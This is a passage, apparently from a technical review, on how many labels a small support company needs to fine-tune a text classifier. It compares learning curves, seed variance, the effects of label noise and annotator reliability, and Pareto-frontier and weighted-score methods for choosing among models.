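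The table gives the median across the 13 tasks and the number of tasks on which each method came within half a point of the paper's score or beat it.

| Method | Share of gap closed | Tasks that reached the paper's score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, correcting its bias towards some labels | 23% | 0 |
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 59% | 3 |
| Jev, optimized questions | 72% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 |

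The difference between 59 and 72 percent is weak evidence that optimized questions work better than encoders. Apart from one task where the encoder's training was unstable, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on average. The evidence is stronger for the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which was significantly more accurate than the encoder on nine tasks and significantly less accurate on none. But it ran only once per task, and its training took up to 56 GiB of GPU memory, far more than a desktop card has.

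The figure of 500 also leaves out the labels that guided choices during training. Choosing between versions of the encoder, the optimized questions and Qwen3.8-27B took another 376 to 1,000 labelled examples each, so each needed 876 to 1,500 in total. Correcting Jev's bias took only 400. When Šuppa and Kopčan refitted the logistic regression on just 50 labels, the optimized questions still closed 55 percent of the gap. But the search for those questions had used the full set, so a team with only 50 labels should expect to close less of it.

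### Measuring how quickly a task rewards labels

*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) proposed summarising each task's learning curve by the area under it, a single number that would make curves easier to compare. Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, with 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. The median accuracy was 49 percent before fine-tuning, 67 percent with 50 examples, 82 percent with 500 and 94 percent with 5,000.

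To compare tasks, they rescaled each accuracy to the share of the possible gain that the model had achieved:

f = (accuracy − accuracy before training) / (best attainable accuracy − accuracy before training)

The best attainable accuracy is the human score or the model's own best score, whichever is higher. The area under the curve (AUC) is the average of f across the data axis. A model makes most of its gain with few labels on a task with an AUC near 1, but needs thousands on a task with an AUC near 0.

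The scale of that axis matters. Je and Raffel define the area as a plain average over every number of examples up to 5,000, but they computed their published values on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, going from 50 to 100 examples counts as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000. They then approximate each curve with a power function:

f = x^p, where x = log n / log 5,000 and p = (1 − AUC) / AUC

The area under x^p between 0 and 1 is 1 / (p + 1), so this choice of p gives the curve the right area. Solving for n gives the number of labels needed to reach a chosen share of the gain:

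n = 5,000^(f^(1/p))

The next table applies these formulas to the tasks with the highest and lowest AUC. Temporal Sequences consists of puzzles about when a person could have done something, and BoolQ is the set of yes-or-no questions that Pecher and colleagues also used.

| | Temporal Sequences | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 25% | 85% |
| Best attainable accuracy | 100% | 90% |
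| AUC | 0.770 | 0.165 |
| p | 0.30 | 5.06 |
| Share of the gain with 50 labels | 79% | 2% |
| Share of the gain with 500 labels | 91% | 20% |
| Labels for 90 percent of the gain | about 400 | about 4,200 |

If the axis showed the number of labels instead of its logarithm, the last row would be 3,500 and 4,900, and the easy task would look almost as demanding as the hard one.

A model can have a low AUC and still do well. Llama already answered 85 percent of the BoolQ questions correctly, so 4,200 labels would raise its accuracy by only 4.5 points. On Temporal Sequences, 400 labels would raise it by 67.5 points. A team therefore needs to know how much accuracy the model could gain, as well as its AUC.

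Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, is closest to the support company's task. Its AUC is 0.434, and accuracy rises from 33 percent to at most 93 percent. By the formula, a model would need about 2,600 labels to achieve 90 percent of that gain, which would bring its accuracy to 87 percent.

Some of the early gains may come from learning the answer format rather than the task. Je and Raffel counted an answer as right only if it matched the label exactly. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25 percent on MMLU before training, no better than guessing among four options. Yet the older Llama 2 7B scored 47 percent on MMLU in the compression tests of Dutta and colleagues. A better prompt might have produced part of the gain without any labels.

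### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Drawing a learning curve up to 5,000 examples requires 5,000 labels, so it can't help someone decide how many to collect beforehand. Je and Raffel therefore looked for a way to predict the area under the curve (AUC) from 32 labelled examples.

They first run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the tenth in which it has the least confidence. Someone labels 32 of these. For each one, they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would adjust the weights. They then measure how similar the gradients are for every pair of examples, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the gradients point the same way, one example teaches the model something that also helps with the others, so a few labels should go a long way. The median similarity gives the prediction:

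predicted AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × median similarity

They tested the method on each of the 30 tasks in turn, using the other 29 to set the two constants. The predicted AUC was off by 0.086 on average. That is accurate enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not to estimate the number of labels precisely. For Temporal Sequences, an error of that size would change the estimate from 400 labels to about 95 or 880.

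Even so, the prediction saved labels. If the goal is 90 percent of the possible gain, a team that labels 5,000 examples at the start would waste about 2,600 on average. A team that adds labels in steps would waste none but would need five extra training runs. A team that starts with the predicted number and adds more if necessary would waste about 700 labels and need one extra run.

The two constants apply only to Llama 3.1 8B. The method also worked for a Mistral and a Qwen model, though less well, and each needed its own constants. Finding them requires fine-tuning the model on many tasks, so the method will suit a small team only if others publish the constants. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most hosted models.

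### Choosing a model from small trials

Je and Raffel predict how one model will do on a new task. A team may instead have one task and many possible models, but too little computing power to train them all on its full dataset. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters for translation, summarisation and following instructions, using datasets that doubled in size from 200 examples up to 1.6 million.

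They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Earlier researchers had found that loss falls along a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Lin and colleagues found that this holds only for large training sets. With few examples, the curve is flatter at first and then becomes steeper. Their formula, the rectified scaling law, covers both parts:

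L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of training examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. B and β set the height and steepness of the curve. D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already knew about the task from its original training. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, new examples add little to that knowledge, so the curve is nearly flat.

With invented values of B = 200, D_l = 100, β = 0.5 and E = 1, the loss is 3.00 before training, 2.82 with 100 examples and 2.67 with 400. It falls to 2.00 with 10,000 and 1.18 with a million. A team that stopped at 400 could easily conclude that more data would hardly help.

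Small trials can also mislead when learning curves start flat and later cross. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, Cerebras-GPT-256M looked best in a trial with about 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT-124M, with half as many parameters, had the lowest loss after training on the full dataset. Choosing by size or by score before training worked even less well. On summarisation, the models that did better before training tended to do worse after it.

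Their selection method, "Accept then Stop", works as follows for each model:

1. Fine-tune the model on the largest sample the team can afford, and record the loss.
2. Halve the sample and repeat, until there are three results.
3. Fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes.
4. Keep halving and adding results until one falls far from the line, which suggests that the sample has reached the flat part of the curve.
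5. Extend the line to the full dataset, and choose the model with the lowest predicted loss.

With samples of at most 1/256 of the data, the chosen model was on average 95 percent of the way from the worst model to the best. All the trials together took at most twice as much compute as one round of training on the largest sample.

The method suits a team with plenty of data and little computing power. The support company has too little data for it. Even 1/512 of 1.6 million examples is 3,200, more than six times the company's 500 labelled messages. Lin and colleagues also found that predictions get worse when every trial falls on the flat part of the curve. A team with a few hundred labels can train each candidate on all of them, which takes minutes for an encoder.

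### Why repeated runs differ

Training the same model twice on the same task gives different scores because parts of the process are random. A number called the random seed determines which examples go into the training set, their order, and the starting values of any new weights.

The choice of training examples, the random seed and the decision about when to stop training all matter more when labels are few. If 5 percent of the support company's messages report a stolen account, a random sample of 50 has an 8 percent chance of containing none. A small training set also leaves many settings of the weights that fit every example but disagree on new ones, and the seed affects which of these the model ends up with. Few labels are left for deciding when to stop training. With 50 training examples, Je and Raffel used at most 10 for this, so a single answer could change when training stopped.

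When Je and Raffel repeated their runs with other seeds, the median difference in accuracy was about 3 points with 50 examples and 1 point with 5,000. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a standard deviation across five seeds of 4.3 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and 0.3 on QQP, which has over 360,000. Differences in difficulty between the two tasks may explain part of this gap. In the most extreme case, Šuppa and Kopčan's encoder scored between 23.1 and 41.5 on one task with the same 500 labels and three different seeds.

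Larger models vary too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a change of seed affected the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or the training method. A standard formula gives the number of runs each model needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference d:

runs per model ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

If s, the standard deviation between runs, is 5.3 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per model, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 43. These are close to the 11 and 40 that the researchers calculated for their own experiments. With three runs per model and a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference would have to be about 7 points to be detected.

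A company that hasn't yet collected labels faces all of this variation, because it doesn't know which examples it will get. Once it has its 500 labelled messages, only the variation in training remains. It can then train several times and keep the version that does best on a separate set of labelled messages. If a published score is the best of many runs, the company can't learn much from it about how well a single run will do.

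### What to report about training data

An evaluation of fine-tuned models should give readers enough to find their own place on the curve:

- Scores at several training sizes, such as 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples and the full dataset, all on the same test set.
- Several runs at each size, with the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs. Small training sets need the most runs, and those runs are also the cheapest.
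- What changed between runs, in particular whether each run used a new sample of labels or only a new seed.
- The total number of labels, including those used to choose settings or decide when to stop.
- The number of training examples in each category.
- The score of a prompted model on the same test set, with its prompt, so that readers can see where fine-tuning begins to pay off.

The support company can plot the start of its own curve by training on 50, 100, 200 and 400 of its messages, several times each, and testing on a separate set. If going from 200 to 400 messages raises accuracy by more than the variation between runs, more labels will probably help. If it doesn't, the curve may have levelled off or may not yet have started to rise, and the simplest way to find out is to label a few hundred more messages.

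## How sensitive a model is to poor training data

Labelling a few hundred more messages helps less if many of the new labels are wrong. Training data can be poor in several ways:

- Some labels are wrong at random, for instance because someone's attention slipped.
- Some labels are wrong in a consistent way, because people confuse two similar categories or misunderstand a rule.
- Some texts have spelling mistakes, missing words or speech-recognition errors, even though their labels are right.
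- Some examples are correct but unlike the real task, as when a company trains on film reviews and then sorts support messages.

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) traces human labelling errors to ambiguous texts, lack of expertise and inattention. Most experiments use random errors, which resemble only the errors caused by inattention.

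### Why errors that agree do more harm

Suppose the support company has three categories, and staff put the wrong label on 40 of 100 billing messages.

| Labels on the 100 billing messages | Billing | Delivery | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Every error goes to delivery | 60 | 40 | 0 |

With random errors, billing leads the next category by 40 labels, so a model that learns the most common label will usually still be right. With systematic errors, the lead is only 20, and chance can more easily reverse it within a small group of similar messages. If 55 labels were wrong, billing would still lead under random errors, with 45 labels to 27 or 28 for each of the others, but delivery would lead under systematic errors and the model would learn the wrong answer.

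Real errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of message. If the 40 wrong labels all belong to refund requests for late parcels, the model learns to send those requests to delivery. A test set labelled by the same staff would then count that answer as correct. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) studied models that find names in text and found that real label errors were harder to handle than simulated ones, because the models memorised the pattern of real errors immediately.

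### The Laya experiments

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect Laya, a typed decision model with about 395 million parameters, on tasks much like the support company's. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote short messages to fit given answers, then chose an answer for each message without seeing the intended one. Khan and Misri kept only the messages for which the two answers matched, which left 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items on matters such as support topics, hardware faults and urgency.

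Laya was fine-tuned 19 times: 12 times on clean labels, twice on clean labels with longer training, and five times with some labels wrong. The comparison is a simple classifier that uses only how often words and short letter sequences occur. The table shows Laya's accuracy on clean labels and its lead over this classifier on the same rows.

| Training rows | Runs | Laya's accuracy | Lead over word counts |
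|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.4% | |
| 143 | 1 | 74.3% | 21.1 points |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6% | 12.5 points |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8% | 8.9 points |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7% | 5.1 points |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8% | 3.8 points |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0% | 1.3 points |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% | 0.9 points |

With all the rows, the 95 percent interval for Laya's lead runs from −1.5 to 3.4 points, so the two may be equally good. On multilingual messages, the word-count classifier scored 78.3 percent and Laya scored 74.5.

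Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Random errors could change a label to any other answer. Confusable errors always changed a given answer to the same wrong one, which was the most common alternative for Laya models trained on clean labels. For example, labels for login problems became labels for password problems.

| Wrong labels, out of 2,818 | Laya's loss | Word-count classifier's loss |
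|---|---|---|
| 10% random | 0.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% random | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 40% random | 8.7 points | 19.5 points |
| 20% confusable | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |

The loss of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from no loss, though its margin of error allows a loss of up to 1.7 points. At a 20 percent error rate, Laya lost more than twice as many points from confusable errors as from random ones. This could be because the wrong labels were consistent, or because they were similar to the correct ones. Khan and Misri can't tell which, because they never tested errors that all used an arbitrary fixed label. They also chose which labels to pair as confusable by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the loss.

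Wrong labels also made Laya underconfident. With random errors in 40 percent of the labels, its average confidence was 24 points below its accuracy, so a company that passes low-confidence messages to staff would pass on too many.

The training and test messages behind these results came from the same synthetic source, with labels from a language model. Generated messages with the same answer resemble each other, so a model would probably need more rows of real messages. Khan and Misri tested only one fine-tuned model and ran each noisy condition once. Scores from the four clean runs on the full data were within 0.1 points of each other, but they may vary more between runs when the model is trained on wrong labels.

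### Cleaning labels or collecting more

The Laya results allow a rough comparison between correcting labels and adding new ones. With 1,413 rows and 20 percent random errors, Laya scored 79.7 percent. Checking all 1,413 labels and correcting the wrong ones would raise accuracy to 85.4 percent, provided the checkers catch every error. Labeling another 1,405 messages at the same error rate would raise it to 83.5 percent, 1.9 points less. Either choice takes about 1,400 decisions, or $235 of staff time at 20 seconds each.

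Cleaning should help even more when the errors mix up similar categories. Khan and Misri estimate that 2,818 rows with 20 percent random errors are worth about 1,098 clean ones, but only 455 if the errors are of this kind. But a checker who mixes up the same categories won't notice these errors, so the company may first have to agree on what its categories mean.

Having three people label every message and taking the majority is an expensive way to clean data, because the same budget covers only a third as many messages. If each label has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is still wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Laya scored 82.7 percent with 987 clean rows and 83.5 percent with 2,818 rows, a fifth of them mislabeled. By these figures, single labels would do at least as well even if voting removed every error.

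In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways to spend a budget of 12,000 labels: one label each on 12,000 texts, or three labels each on 4,000. Across four tasks and three models of very different sizes, one label per text always scored higher. On offensive language, the average scores were 81.5 with one label per text and 80.4 with three.

They also tried spending most of the budget on single labels and the rest on relabelling texts whose labels looked wrong. They labelled 10,000 texts once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts whose label the model rated least probable. This method scored 81.6 on offensive language. It scored 59.1 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 58.7 for single labels. The gains are small, and the largest model did slightly worse on offensive language, but the method is easy to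 copy. The support company could train a model on its existing labels and have staff recheck the messages whose labels the model rates least probable.

Methods that try to compensate for wrong labels during training are a less dependable remedy. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) found that these methods didn't always improve BERT and sometimes made it worse.

### Badly written texts and unsuitable examples

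In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) compared the effects of wrong labels and bad writing in training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 to judge reviews, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French. They introduced wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical errors into 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples and tested every model on clean examples.

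Wrong answers in the training data did the most harm. On reviews, typing and grammatical errors never changed accuracy by more than half a point, while wrong labels on 40 percent of examples lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 91.3 to 75.5 percent. That drop overstates the effect of ordinary mistakes, because Li and Sen mislabeled the examples with the most influence on training. When they chose examples at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3 percent. Bad writing sometimes improved results, as when grammatical errors in the training passages raised Qwen2's question-answering score from 68.0 to as much as 70.7.

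Errors in the input reduce a model's accuracy more when it was trained only on clean text. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested how well models find events in Bangla text. Encoders trained on clean news scored higher than text-generating models on clean inputs but lost more on noisy ones. XLM-R large, an encoder, lost 11.4 points on average, while Gemma 3 4B, a text-generating model, lost 2.9 with the simpler of two prompts. Adding noisy examples to the training data narrowed the gap, so the support company should leave customers' spelling mistakes in its training messages.

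The effect of poor training data also depends on the kind of error. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that the performance of very different models declines at nearly the same rate when words are missing but at different rates when letters are wrong. One wrong letter can make a tokenizer split the whole word differently, which disturbs the input more than a missing word does.

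The suitability of training examples can matter more than their number. QLoRA (2023), which introduced a memory-saving training method, compared models trained on 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 examples from each of three collections of instructions and answers. More examples or more passes through them raised scores on the MMLU exam questions by at most 0.5 points, while the choice of collection made a difference of 1.5 to 8 points. The experiment didn't count wrong answers in the collections, so the result concerns suitability more than label noise. Models trained on FLAN v2, one of the collections, did particularly well on the exam questions but worst on a test of conversation. Because even the smallest samples had 50,000 examples, the result doesn't mean that a company with 500 would gain little from more.

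### Do equally accurate models lose equally much?

Label noise is worth including in a comparison only if models with the same accuracy on clean data lose different amounts on noisy data. Few researchers have tested this directly. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) tested it with two encoders, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, which sorted products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. Wu and colleagues compared seven models at sorting steps from how-to articles into 158 goals. To imitate human errors, they swapped some training texts for similar ones from other categories. The table shows scores, in percent, for pairs of models that scored similarly on clean data.

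| Models | Clean data | Noisy data | Noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, word counts | 86.9, 85.9 | 78.1, 66.4 | 40%, random | Khan and Misri |
| RoBERTa, ModernBERT | 81.7, 80.0 | 61.0, 60.0 | 20%, random | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama-2 7B, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.1, 94.4 | 85.1, 57.7 | 40%, flipped | Li and Sen |
| XLNet, BERT | 59.8, 60.3 | 50.2, 48.2 | 60%, similar texts | Wu and colleagues |

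The first pair is the best evidence that models with similar scores can lose different amounts when trained on poor data, since the gap between them grew from one point to almost 12. However, that pair compares a modern encoder with a much simpler method, and the two standard encoders in the second row lost almost the same amount as each other.

The large difference between Llama-2 and Qwen2 is unreliable. When Li and Sen repeated the noisy Llama-2 training with three other random seeds, the model scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. The best run lost no accuracy, while the worst did worse than guessing. Anyone who trains a model only once should worry about that spread at least as much as about the average drop in accuracy.

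In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the seven models lost between 9.5 and 12.1 points at 60 percent noise. BART had the highest accuracy at every noise level up to 40 percent, and RoBERTa overtook it only at 60. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) likewise reports that noise below 30 percent did little damage to BERT, a 3-billion-parameter Llama or an older word-based method. Above that level, Llama's accuracy dropped sharply, but the three had different accuracies to begin with.

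Prompting can change the models' ranking at a much lower level of label noise. Gupta and colleagues' own method prompts Qwen3-32B and adds rules that the model wrote earlier from its mistakes on labelled examples. It scored 76.7 percent on clean data, behind both encoders. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, it scored 73.4 percent, while the encoders fell to between 67 and 68 percent. Wrong labels can spoil the rules but can't change the model's weights. On two other datasets, the encoders led by 15 to 23 points on clean data, so reversing the ranking there might take much more noise.

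The task also makes a large difference. Random errors in 20 percent of labels lowered ModernBERT's score on Flipkart by 20 points but lowered the score of Laya, which contains a larger version of ModernBERT, by only 3.4. Flipkart had about 35 training examples per category, while Khan and Misri had about 78 per answer and far fewer possible answers. The metrics also differ, since Gupta and colleagues used macro F1.

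The way a team trains a model also affects how sensitive it is to poor training data. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) compares two versions of one fine-tuning method, which averaged 84.0 and 83.0 on 13 clean datasets. With 30 percent of labels wrong, they averaged 50.3 and 59.5, respectively.

The evidence is thin. It shows that models with equal accuracy on clean data can differ in accuracy on noisy data, but it isn't enough to rank models by robustness in general. Robustness to one kind of noise also doesn't imply robustness to another. RoBERTa and ModernBERT performed equally badly with wrong labels, but when Gupta and colleagues damaged the test texts instead, RoBERTa lost 9 points on average and ModernBERT lost 17.

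### A test that an evaluator could run

An evaluator could measure sensitivity to label noise as follows:

1. Check the labels of a training set and a test set carefully.
2. Make copies of the training set with 10, 20 and 40 percent random errors and one with 20 percent confusable errors. Choose the confusable pairs from training data, not from the test items.
3. Fine-tune every model on the same copies, choosing settings and stopping points with equally noisy labels, since a real team would have nothing better.
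4. Repeat each run with several seeds, and report the average, the spread and the worst score for each copy.
5. Test a prompted model too. If its prompt uses no labelled examples, its score will be the same at every noise level.

Comparing two models' losses takes about twice as many runs as comparing their scores, because each loss is a difference between two averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, detecting a 2-point difference in loss takes about eight runs of each model on each copy. That is 80 runs for two models, which is practical for small encoders but not for large models.

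Practitioners need to know how noisy their own labels are to use the results. If the support company carefully rechecks 200 random labels and finds 16 wrong, its label error rate is 8 percent, plus or minus about 4 points. The company should then choose a model by its score near that error rate, not by how little its score drops, since a model whose score drops more may still score higher.

Khan and Misri estimated the label noise in their own data by having a second language model answer the test items. Its answers differed from 3.5 percent of the labels. They calculate that errors at that rate would lower Laya's score by about 0.1 points if they were random, and by 1.3 points if each replaced the correct answer with one easily confused with it. In about half the disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the second model chose the easily confused answer, so the true loss is probably between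 those two figures.

### Learning which annotators to trust

When several people label the data, some are usually more reliable than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while they train the model. They treat every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label y from annotator i) = βᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

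K is the number of categories, and βᵢ is annotator i's reliability, from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (perfect). Training adjusts the model's weights and every β together to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. If an annotator often contradicts what the model has learned from the others, that annotator's β falls and their labels have less influence on training.

Suppose there are three categories and the model gives "billing" a probability of 2 percent for a message that an annotator labelled "billing". If the annotator's β is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of about 5 percent, and the model can raise this a lot by changing its prediction. If β is 0.1, the probability is already 30 percent, because the formula treats the label as mostly a guess. The label therefore pulls the model towards "billing" about 50 times as strongly when β is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

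Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with labels from real annotators. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Flan-T5 Base, a model with 250 million parameters. Dawid–Skene is a 1979 method that estimates each annotator's typical errors and combines the labels before training.

| Dataset | One label per text: ordinary training | One label per text: REALM | All labels: ordinary training | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
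|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM helps most when each text has only one label, which makes voting impossible. It needs only a record of who labelled what, which the support company can keep at no cost. But Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately combined the most and least reliable annotators in each dataset, so an ordinary team should expect smaller gains. On the emotions dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

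The method also assumes that unreliable annotators guess at random. In simulations with one good annotator and two bad ones, REALM improved the largest model's accuracy by 17 points on average when the errors were random. When each bad annotator kept making the same mistakes, the gain was 5 points. If all the company's staff misunderstand the refund rule in the same way, their labels will agree and REALM will treat them as reliable.

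## Combining several measures into one choice

A team that has measured accuracy, latency, memory, cost and the effect of poor labels will seldom find one model that is best at everything. It can set limits, such as a maximum response time, and choose the most accurate model that meets them. It can discard every model that another matches or beats on all measures, which leaves the Pareto frontier. Or it can combine the measures into a weighted score and choose the model with the highest score.

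### Setting limits first

Limits suit requirements that a model either meets or fails, such as fitting into a GPU's memory. The selection method in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) starts by removing any model that breaks a hard rule, for instance on data protection. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) recommends doing the easiest checks first. A team can measure a model's accuracy in a trial run and work out its memory use from its size and numerical precision, so it can rule out many models before measuring latency and energy on the real hardware.

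*FormBharo* (2026) selected a language model for a voice agent that helps people in rural India fill in forms. It first dropped every model with a p95 latency of 5 seconds or more, or an accuracy of 90 percent or less. Six models passed, and none beat another on accuracy, latency and cost at once, so the paper compared them with a weighted score and varied the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9.

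A team can also set limits on measures such as cost and response time, then choose the most accurate model that meets them. This rule is simple, but it ignores how far a model is from each limit. A model that is 0.1 points more accurate is chosen even if it costs ten times as much, provided it stays within the budget. If the time limit is 5 seconds, a much better model that takes 5.1 seconds is rejected. A team can guard against this by moving each limit a little to see whether the choice changes.

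### The Pareto frontier

Model A dominates model B if A is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, July 2026) tested 41 open models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, at sorting short messages by what the writer wants. The models received a list of categories but no examples. Accuracy is an average over eight English datasets, weighted so that three older benchmarks count as one. The comparison excludes one model that had answered a different selection of questions. Of the other 40, 11 are on the Pareto frontier for accuracy, time per message and number of parameters, meaning that no other model is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

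| Model | Parameters | Time per message | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.14 billion | 9.7 ms | 4.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 0.36 billion | 10.6 ms | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 6.7 ms | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.5 billion | 9.0 ms | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 10.4 ms | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 13.6 ms | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 billion | 16.0 ms | 51.2% |
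| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 20.6 ms | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | 20.8 ms | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 45.6 ms | 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7 billion | 48.5 ms | 66.0% |

A team can ignore the 29 models that are not on the frontier. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for example, is as large as the Mistral model but slower, at 55.0 milliseconds, and less accurate, at 64.6 percent.

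A model can be on the frontier without being any good. SmolLM2-135M-Instruct gets 4.3 percent of messages right and is there only because no other model is as small. Qwen2.5-3B is there because it is 0.2 milliseconds faster than its instruction-trained version, though it is 9.4 points less accurate.

The frontier also depends on what the team measures. If GPU memory replaces the number of parameters in these results, a twelfth model, TinyLlama-1.1B, joins the frontier. If the team ignores size, both SmolLM2 models drop out, leaving nine models. Adding resistance to typing errors would bring in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points on misspelled messages, while other models of similar accuracy lost 6.9 or more. With enough measures, nearly every model is best at some combination of them.

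Chance also affects which models are on the frontier. Qwen2-7B-Instruct misses it by 1.4 points of average accuracy, yet it had the highest score on MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, at 71.8 percent compared with 62.2 for the Mistral model. Even on that dataset, with 500 messages, Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the top five models. Xie and colleagues, whose method searches for good combinations of models, allow for such uncertainty by subtracting one standard deviation from each quality estimate and adding one to each cost estimate before they check which combinations dominate others.

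Even a perfectly measured frontier doesn't determine which of its models a team should use. Zellinger and Thomson point out that it offers no way to compare a cheap model that makes mistakes with an expensive one that makes few. Moving from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to the Mistral model raises accuracy by 2.8 points but adds 27.7 milliseconds per message and 7.7 gigabytes of memory. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the added time and memory depends on the user.

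### Prices instead of limits

Zellinger and Thomson propose putting a price on each mistake and each second of delay. They suspect that researchers favour fixed budgets because the IT industry is used to them, and argue that budgets will matter less as AI takes on work that earns money. They show that the two approaches are equivalent under certain mathematical conditions, meaning that every set of prices has a set of limits that leads to the same choice, and vice versa.

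A user who doesn't know the exact prices can work out which model is best for each range of prices. In the earlier invented example, the small, medium and large models are all on the frontier. If latency costs nothing, the small model is best when a mistake costs less than 9.5 cents, the medium one between 9.5 cents and $1.20, and the large one above $1.20. The support company's estimate of 50 cents per mistake could be off by a factor of two in either direction without changing its choice.

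A known weakness of adding up measures with fixed weights is that some models on the frontier can't have the highest total under any weights. Nine models in the table are on the frontier for accuracy and time alone, but only four of them can have the highest weighted sum: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the Mistral model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can't, although it is the most accurate model within a limit of 46 milliseconds.

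Zellinger and Thomson consider this a minor problem because a team can mix two models. If it sent a random 89 percent of messages to the Mistral model and the rest to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it would average 45.5 milliseconds and 65.7 percent accuracy, which beats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both. But the server would need 19.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 15.0, and most messages would still take longer than 46 milliseconds. Mixing therefore improves averages but doesn't help a team meet a limit on memory or on the time each message takes.

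### How Dynaboard computes its score

Many users can't put a price on a gigabyte or on fairness. Dynaboard, which turned the utility argument against accuracy rankings into a working leaderboard, estimates exchange rates from the models themselves. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, explain that developers upload their models, and the site runs them all on identical hardware. It records five measures:

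- **Performance** is accuracy, F1 or whatever quality score suits the task.
- **Throughput** is the number of examples per second, processed one at a time without a GPU.
- **Memory** is the average number of gigabytes in use. The site subtracts it from a maximum to get "memory saved", so that more is better, as with the other measures.
- **Fairness** is the percentage of predictions that stay the same when software changes the gender of words such as "he", or replaces names with ones typical of another ethnic group.
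- **Robustness** is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after typing errors and small changes of wording.

To convert a measure M into points of performance, the site sorts the models by performance and compares each with the next one down:

rate(M) = average of |M_i − M_(i+1)| / (performance_i − performance_(i+1))

The Dynascore is then

Dynascore = Σ w_M × M / rate(M)

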